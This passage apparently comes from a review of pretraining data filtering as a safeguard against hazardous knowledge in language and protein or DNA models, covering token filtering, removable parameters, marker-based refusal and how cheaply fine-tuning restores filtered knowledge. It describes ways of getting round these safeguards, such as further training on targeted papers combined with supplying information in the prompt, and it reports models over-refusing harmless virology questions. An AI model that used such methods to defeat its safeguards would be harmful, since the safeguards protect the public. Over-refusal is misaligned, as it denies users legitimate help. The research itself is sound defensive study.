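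Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that scores well in tests can still be a poor filter. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones and used those to compare classifiers. A large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A small model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small one. This combination slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, recall measured on artificial documents may also be misleading.

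### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous text is often only a sentence or two in a document about something else, so a document filter has to delete the whole document or leave those sentences in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving the closely related field of biology. They counted diagnosis, treatment and human physiology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

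Only about 23 percent of the documents in the training collection had no medical tokens. In about 40 percent, medical tokens made up a tenth or less of the text, and in the other 37 percent they made up more. The document filter flagged just 18 percent of the documents, so it missed much of the medical text scattered through the rest. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents weren't medical.

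To label tokens, the researchers ran documents through an existing model with 9 billion parameters and used a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activity into thousands of features. A language model then picked out about 600 features that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule extended the labels from single words to whole phrases. This process was too slow for the full collection, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier to imitate it. The classifier reads text in both directions because a word like "virus" can be medical or computing-related depending on the words around it.

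They then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. With masking, the model still reads the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps sentences coherent, though the model may learn something from the words it reads. Removal also skips training on those predictions, and it replaces each medical word with a blank placeholder. This prevents the model from learning from the words but leaves gaps in the text.

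Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens they filtered from 3 to 50 percent. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering hurt the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did.

### How the filtered models performed

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, they compared a model trained on the unfiltered data with three trained on filtered versions, which had whole documents removed, medical tokens masked, or medical tokens removed.

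Only the largest models were tested on questions, because smaller ones did badly even without filtering. After further training on general multiple-choice questions, all the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of the exams and on the medical part of MMLU. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

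The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the replies. Token filtering cut the share of correct replies by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, or up to 20 according to a figure caption. Document filtering reduced it less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, because it had learned only the temperature sense of "cold".

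### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To put a single number on the delay, Rathi and Radford used the loss on medical articles. Let C_f be the training compute of a filtered model, and let C_b be the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The effective-compute slowdown is then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal was therefore only as good on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

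At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the size of the matching unfiltered model is

$$\frac{1{,}816 \text{ million}}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 22 \text{ million parameters}$$

Such a model would have trained on about 430 million tokens, compared with 36 billion for the filtered one. Larger models generally need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters would probably reach the same loss within the first few percent of training. By this measure, a model trained with token removal ends up knowing about as much medicine as an unfiltered model knows near the start of training.

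The exact figure of 7,000 is doubtful. The largest model in the series used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters, so the trained models can directly support a slowdown of up to about 890. The appendix describes the calculation as linear interpolation on a log-log plot of loss against compute, but reaching 7,000 requires extending the line beyond the data unless the researchers included a smaller unfiltered model. The appendix does list a model with 13 million parameters, which would bring 7,000 within range, but the text mentions that size only as part of a classifier. The figure is best read as "probably thousands". The figure for document filtering is more reliable, because it corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, well inside the range.

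The slowdown is calculated from the curve for unfiltered models, so a slowdown of 7,000 also doesn't mean that 7,000 times more compute would restore the missing knowledge. Filtered models improve more slowly on medical text. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the medical loss by 10 percent for unfiltered models and by 5 percent for filtered ones. A filtered model with a slowdown of 7,000 then has a loss about 1.5 times that of an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer who trained only on more filtered text would need about 80 million times as much compute to match the unfiltered model's loss, if the trend continued that far. If the developer put the medical text back, far less compute would be enough.

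Finally, the loss is an average over all the words in a medical article, most of which don't convey rare facts. A high loss shows that a model predicts medical text poorly overall, but not which facts it lacks.

### Filtering only part of the run

Filtering only the later part of pretraining could save money, but it may work much less well, even though rare facts can fade after a model learns them. Rathi and Radford started masking medical tokens at different points in pretraining, in models with up to 521 million parameters. Waiting until 40 percent of the way through made the filtering about ten times less effective.

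The models had evidently kept a good deal of medicine from the early text, even though they then went most of the run without training on medical words. This is consistent with the findings on forgetting, which concerned individual passages and quiz questions. A subject's vocabulary and typical sentences recur in thousands of documents, and some of them still appear in text on neighbouring subjects such as biology. Late filtering might still remove rare facts that the model saw only once or twice near the start, but the medical loss is too coarse to show whether it does.

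### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated the two main kinds of filtering on the same collection of web text, using models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. The table shows how much each filter raised the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data.

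| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering again did much more damage to medicine. Its effect grew with model size, though Glarou and Jaggi also filtered more tokens in the largest model (20 percent instead of 15). The effect of document filtering didn't grow. A constant gap in loss can still mean a growing slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as models improve.

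The table also gives less support to the claim that token filtering offers a better tradeoff. With both methods, loss rose about three to four times as much on medicine as on biology. Rathi and Radford compared the methods across many thresholds, which tests the tradeoff better than one setting for each method, but the advantage they found for token filtering may depend on the thresholds and the measure.

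Glarou and Jaggi also added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the deleted medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. In the largest model, this raised the loss on medicine by 4.09, more than token filtering did, and the loss on biology by 0.59, less than token filtering did.

Evidence from models trained on protein sequences instead of text supports the trend with size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins and compared their predictions with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, so the gap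 widened. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases. Maiwald and colleagues add that another group found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

An explanation for the widening gap comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They masked the training signal for single skills, such as how to reply to a check in chess, and compared models that were equally good at everything else. If training keeps a share f of the skill's examples, the model's odds of a right answer, as a fraction of an unfiltered model's odds, are roughly

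$$\frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

Here τ is how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the training data, relative to how much it learns from the skill's own examples. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 in weak models to about 0.014 in strong ones. A weak model can learn a good part of what it needs to play in check from ordinary games, but the finer points come mainly from positions that involve a check.

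If a filter misses 2 percent of the examples (f = 0.02), a weak model's odds are 15 percent of what they would be without filtering, and a strong model's are 3.4 percent. In the strong model, the missed examples contribute more to the odds than the rest of the data does.

At equal skill in the rest of chess, the delay hardly depended on model size between 10 million and 3 billion parameters. So the gap seems to widen with size only because larger models are better in general. The formula also fitted a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with the training signal kept for 30 percent of the places where its text stated a country's capital, though capitals are very common facts. For several skills in other domains, the formula was quite inaccurate until the researchers fitted additional numbers to the data.

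### What an imperfect filter lets through

The effect of a filter on a single fact depends on how many documents state it. If a filter catches each relevant document with probability r, and its errors are independent, then for a fact in k documents

$$\text{expected documents left} = k(1-r), \qquad P(\text{none left}) = r^k$$

The table shows the result for a recall of 98 percent.

| Documents that state the fact | Expected number left | Chance that none is left |
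|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 20 | almost zero |
| 10,000 | 200 | almost zero |

If a fact appears in 1,000 documents, about 20 of them remain after filtering, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. A fact in ten documents disappears entirely about 82 percent of the time, and if it survives, it is usually in a single document. Filtering is therefore most likely to eliminate the rarest facts, and those that remain are mostly common knowledge in the subject. In the lacquer bowl example, the model would still learn that lacquer hardens in humid air, but the filter would probably remove the one research paper that describes the additive.

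Filtering also makes it harder for a fact to reach the critical mixing ratio that Gu and colleagues measured, below which a model can't learn the fact at all. If only one relevant document in 50 remains, a fact has to start out 50 times as common to reach that ratio. By their exponent, a model would have to be about 30 times as large to make up for this.

A real filter's errors are not independent. Documents that state the same obscure fact may share an unusual term, a language or a type of website that the classifier handles badly. In the extreme case, the filter catches every document for 98 percent of facts and none for the other 2 percent. Its recall would still be around 98 percent, but a fact in ten documents would have a 2 percent chance of surviving in all ten. Whether a fact leaked would then depend on how people write about it, not on how rare it is. To learn which facts leak, researchers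 would have to follow individual facts through a real filter, and none of these studies did.

Label errors matter most when the filter is already good. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less and less. They could make up for a poor classifier by setting its threshold so low that it removed nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of other text. Large enough models could still learn the other subjects from what was left, though all the heavily filtered models did somewhat worse on them.

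Larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents that filtering misses could affect them more. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering might therefore shrink again in very large models, and call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear whether larger models will need more thorough filtering.

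A model may also work out some of what the filter removed. The same review concludes that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. This is plausibly because a model that knows the rest of a field can infer much of what a narrow filter removes. This limits what the table implies, because a model may still work out a rare fact that follows from common ones, even if the filter deleted every document that states it.

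### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Instead of deleting hazardous text, developers can let the model learn from it in a small part of the network and then erase that part. Shilov and colleagues set aside a few components in every layer for this purpose. Each piece of training text then falls into one of three groups:

- Text labelled hazardous changes only the parameters that the developers have set aside.
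- For text that is confidently labelled harmless, training switches those parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual.

When training ends, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The main argument for this method is that a hazardous document the classifier misses mostly changes the reserved parameters, because these have already specialised in the subject. With ordinary filtering, the same document would train the whole model. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly unlabelled text changed each part of the network.

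They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They then left a growing share of the Spanish text unlabelled. Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a little Spanish got through, while the effect of localization declined more slowly. In models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased.

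In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared localization with a filter that deleted only articles classed as biology and a stricter one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of performance on other topics, localization left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Localization took about 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

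Maiwald and colleagues also point out that one training run can produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. However, somebody could steal the complete model. The bilingual model's English was also somewhat worse than with filtering. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use, and none of it separates rare facts from common ones. The method's ability to absorb missed documents would matter most for common hazardous facts, since a rare fact seldom has any.

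### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model should learn hazardous knowledge so that it can tell which questions to refuse. Hazardous and harmless biology share most of their vocabulary, so a model that learns to refuse without this knowledge tends to refuse harmless questions too.

Token Inoculation takes a finished model and trains it further on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. The researchers then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, teaching it to answer when the marker comes before the reply and to refuse when the marker is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker when the public uses it.

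The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model. The general score is an average over the biology, virology and non-science parts of MMLU.

| Training | WMDP biology | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (the best of the methods compared) | 22.9% | 72.7% |

A score below 25 percent is possible because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Across five models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, Token Inoculation gave the best balance of the methods that Lee and colleagues compared, but it lowered the smallest model's general score from 63.9 to 49.8 percent. When it had to write out its answers, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 88 percent of the hazardous questions, but also 30 percent of the virology questions in MMLU.

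Lee and colleagues made their training questions from the same collection of papers as WMDP's biology questions, so the model might refuse less reliably when a hazardous question comes from another source. They also didn't compare their method with a model trained on filtered data from the start.

Rathi and Radford's results are evidence that a model doesn't always have to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

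The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what the model has to do. A token-filtered model can apparently distinguish a subject it has trained on from one it hasn't, which is enough to refuse every medical question. But in a further test, small token-filtered models were much worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Lee and colleagues have in mind a developer who wants a model to answer most questions in a field and refuse a few, which would be harder with a filtered model.

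Marking doesn't delay hazardous knowledge, because developers deliberately let the model learn it, and the protection depends on who controls the marker. Typing the marker into a question didn't help users bypass the refusals, as the model refused 89 percent of the hazardous questions with the marker and 86 percent without it. In the fine-tuning data, however, the marker came directly before the answer, where only the model's operator can insert text. Anyone who obtained the parameters could put it there too, so Lee and colleagues recommend the method only for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

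## How easily can filtered knowledge be restored after pretraining?

Filtering may only delay a model's acquisition of hazardous knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can train it further on text they choose. If a short period of further training restores the filtered knowledge, someone other than the developer decides when the model acquires it. Tests of the pretraining checkpoints would not detect this later acquisition.

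### What the filters removed in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by an annealing phase of 50 billion tokens. They compared two main filters. In the first phase, both removed the 8.42 percent of documents that contained at least two terms from the keyword list described earlier. In the annealing phase, the strong filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36 percent of documents. The weak filter removed only the documents that met this rule and that a classifier also flagged, which were 4.96 percent. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

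In an appendix, the researchers also report results from using the classifier in the first phase. The table shows all the combinations. The first two scores are for the stricter versions of the WMDP biology test described earlier.

| First phase | Annealing phase | Robust set | Options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
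| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

When the researchers scored the options separately, every filtered model was within two points of the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the robust set, the filtered models stayed 9 to 12 points above chance, though some of that margin may come from remaining shortcuts rather than knowledge of biology. Filtering did little harm to general ability. Averaged over MMLU and three tests of language and common sense, the filtered models scored between 55.5 and 57.9 percent, and the unfiltered model scored 56.1 percent.

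If models had learned much from relevant text that slipped through in the annealing phase, the one trained with the weak filter should have scored clearly higher than the one trained with the strong filter. It scored 2.3 points higher on one version of the test but 1.4 points lower on the other. Each version has only about a thousand questions, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. The two models in the last rows of the table show the same pattern, and their scores differ even less when the options are scored separately.

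This is only weak evidence that leaks in the annealing phase are harmless. The classifier had a very low threshold for flagging documents, so most of what it let through was probably ordinary biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model with a much looser filter, which would be a better test of leaks, but they left it out of this comparison.

The filters also had limited knowledge to remove, because the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model when it scored about 50 percent on the full set of biology questions and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. Other open models of similar size have learned more. On the robust set, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 58 percent and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filters would keep a model trained that thoroughly so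 close to chance.

### How long the filtered models resisted further training

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on relevant biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Some of these papers had been used to write the benchmark's questions, so the training text contained many of the answers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

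The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06 percent of what the models had already trained on, or about 73 of their pretraining batches. Maiwald and colleagues describe this as the most training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that a single run would cost less than $100 in computing, while O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount that their models resisted. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, because even the fairly harmless WMDP was expensive to create and collecting truly hazardous material might require scarcer expertise. But they didn't test how much the quality of the text matters.

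Further training on unrelated text, Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. This is probably because a model protected by circuit breaking has already learned the facts and further training only has to make them accessible again, whereas a filtered model still has to learn them.

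A model's score can rise after further training even if the model hasn't gained true knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the annealing phase, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the real facts harder to learn. The documents seemed to slow later learning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but they often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach true answers, and the researchers suspect that the models instead became familiar with the language of biology and better at exploiting clues in the questions.

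There is also some doubt about whether the filtered models resisted because they lacked the information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, eliminated and even reversed the filtered model's disadvantage in learning speed without changing what either model knew at the start. This seriously challenges the usual explanation, but the comparison lasted only 293 steps, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000.

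### Why estimates for language models differ so much

Other experiments give very different figures for how much text a filtered model needs to regain the removed knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured this in the small models they had trained on Wikipedia with biology removed. The strictly filtered model needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology, as did the model whose biology knowledge they had confined to removable parameters and then erased. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone unlearning needed only about 13 million.

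Glarou and Jaggi found far less resistance to relearning in their experiments with medicine. After document filtering, their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, needed only about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. After token filtering, it needed 0.23 million. When they combined document filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during pretraining, it needed 2.09 million.

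Measuring average loss may explain much of the contrast. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is far too short to state most of the medical facts in a large web collection. But the filtered model could have learned from that much text how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had little practice with that style either. The filtered model could therefore reach the same average loss by learning the style, while still lacking many facts that the unfiltered model knew.

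All the text in Shilov and colleagues' experiment came from Wikipedia. Their filtered model already knew how encyclopaedia articles are written, so it had to catch up by learning biology. This could help explain why it needed about 900 times as much text, though the experiments also differed in their models, filters and subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that loss on papers and knowledge of facts can diverge. They continued training their two largest models well after the loss on medical papers had matched the unfiltered model's. At the end, the models with active suppression still did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone.

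Document filtering became no harder to reverse as the models grew. Restoring the knowledge took 0.13 million tokens of text at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1 billion, even though the larger model had trained on about nine times as much text. In these experiments, scale helped only with active suppression, where the amount rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million tokens, although the researchers used a gentler suppression setting for the largest model.

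### Supplied information and stored knowledge

A filtered model can use a fact it hasn't learned if the prompt contains it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did well on questions about biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

The filters therefore removed knowledge without removing the model's ability to read about the subject. But when the model reads a fact in its prompt, it doesn't acquire the fact in the sense used so far, because its parameters stay the same and it can't recall the fact once the text is no longer in the prompt.

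An important limit of the test is that a model could pass by finding the right sentence in the abstract and matching it to an option, which is much easier than using the information to solve a new problem. The researchers asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

In the lacquer example, a model that had never trained on text about lacquer could repeat the fact that an additive halves the hardening time after reading it. To work out why a bowl had failed to harden, it might also need to know how humidity and thickness affect lacquer. Somebody could supply that background too, but they would have to know what was missing. The experiment doesn't show how well filtered models handle such problems.

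Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made the models worse at using hazardous information from the prompt. A model with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attempts to obtain such information than a model with either one alone. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack in which they trained the model further and also put the hazardous information in the prompt.

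A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this limit of filtering to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could store the sensitive documents separately and let the filtered model consult them only when working for trusted users. This works only if the company controls both the model and the documents, so it wouldn't protect an open-weight model.

### What happens in models of biological sequences

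Developers also filter the training data of models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Such a model learns to predict parts of a sequence from the rest, much as a language model predicts words. Developers remove viral sequences from the data, and researchers then measure how well the model predicts those sequences or the results of laboratory experiments on them.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of such tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters. Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

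The researchers trained the model further on related viruses, holding out one species as a test. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had seen in pretraining. They then held out a whole genus, a group of related species, in two tests. In one, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a sequence, fell by about 20 percent in 1,000 steps but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In the other, perplexity had hardly changed after 2,000 steps.

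Further training also improved the model's predictions of laboratory measurements. The average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 in 2,000 steps, close to the result for a protein model trained on viruses. Both correlations are low, since a perfect ranking would score 1.

Evo 2 already seemed to contain some of this information. Without training it further, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to predict the measurements from the model's internal activity. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with measurements not used in the fitting. The same procedure gave about 0.10 with a language model that had not trained on DNA sequences, so roughly two thirds of the result may reflect what the formula learned from the measured examples rather than what Evo 2 had learned about viruses.

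Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough on its own, but add that their results don't show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat. Because they had no copy of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, they could show that the model improved, but not how much knowledge the filter had removed or whether further training had restored it all.

Maiwald and colleagues studied this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein models, each on about 315 billion tokens. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms. The researchers then trained filtered models on the missing proteins and considered performance recovered once it matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size.

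The table shows how much computation the models with the widest filter needed before they could predict viral sequences as well as their unfiltered counterparts. The results are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Computation needed, in units of 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
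| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

Even for the largest model, this would cost less than $80. At every model size, it would take under half a percent of the computation used in pretraining, by the usual estimate. Restoring the models' ability to predict laboratory measurements cost less. In the process, the models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins but improved much more on viral ones.

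The computation needed to restore filtered knowledge rose steeply with model size. Larger models learned faster from each step, but filtering had left them further behind. Part of the increase occurred because each token takes more computation in a larger model. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, computation per token rose about fourfold, which could account for the whole increase in the table between those sizes. The evidence that larger models also need more data therefore comes mainly from the smaller sizes.

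Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also trained for 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 used for the original models of this type. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so it might be larger after a full run. Their cost estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. This might matter more for specialised text than for proteins, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

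### Why related knowledge may return before isolated facts

The two studies of biological models are consistent if recovery depends on how closely the new data resemble the missing data. Species in the same genus share much of their genetic sequence, so a model that trains on several of them can predict much of another's sequence without seeing it. More distantly related species share less, which would explain why Wei and colleagues saw little improvement when they left out a whole genus.

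Maiwald and colleagues likewise found little transfer between families of viruses, which are larger groups than genera. Filtering out only some families hurt performance mainly on those families. However, further training on permitted data (laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins) closed 63 percent of the filtered model's original gap on the viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. The filter had apparently removed some general ability to predict such measurements, which the model could learn from other proteins.

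Written knowledge probably divides in a similar way. A model can work out some missing facts from related text, as in the earlier lacquer examples, but restoring an isolated fact requires text that states it.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. They suggest that filtering lasts longer when it removes precise facts found in a few documents than when it targets a way of responding, such as complying with harmful requests, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. When these models were trained to comply with harmful requests, they were only slightly more resistant than unfiltered ones.

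Suppose, for illustration, that a filter removes all the documents on a subject, and with them 10,000 facts. Of these, 6,000 follow from general patterns that appear in hundreds of the documents, while the other 4,000 each appear in only one. Somebody then trains the model on a random tenth of the missing documents. That sample would contain every general pattern many times, but only about 400 of the isolated facts. If the model learned everything it could from the sample, it would recover about 6,400 of the 10,000 facts. A tester who looked only at the overall score would conclude that most of the knowledge had returned, although nine in ten of the isolated facts were still missing.
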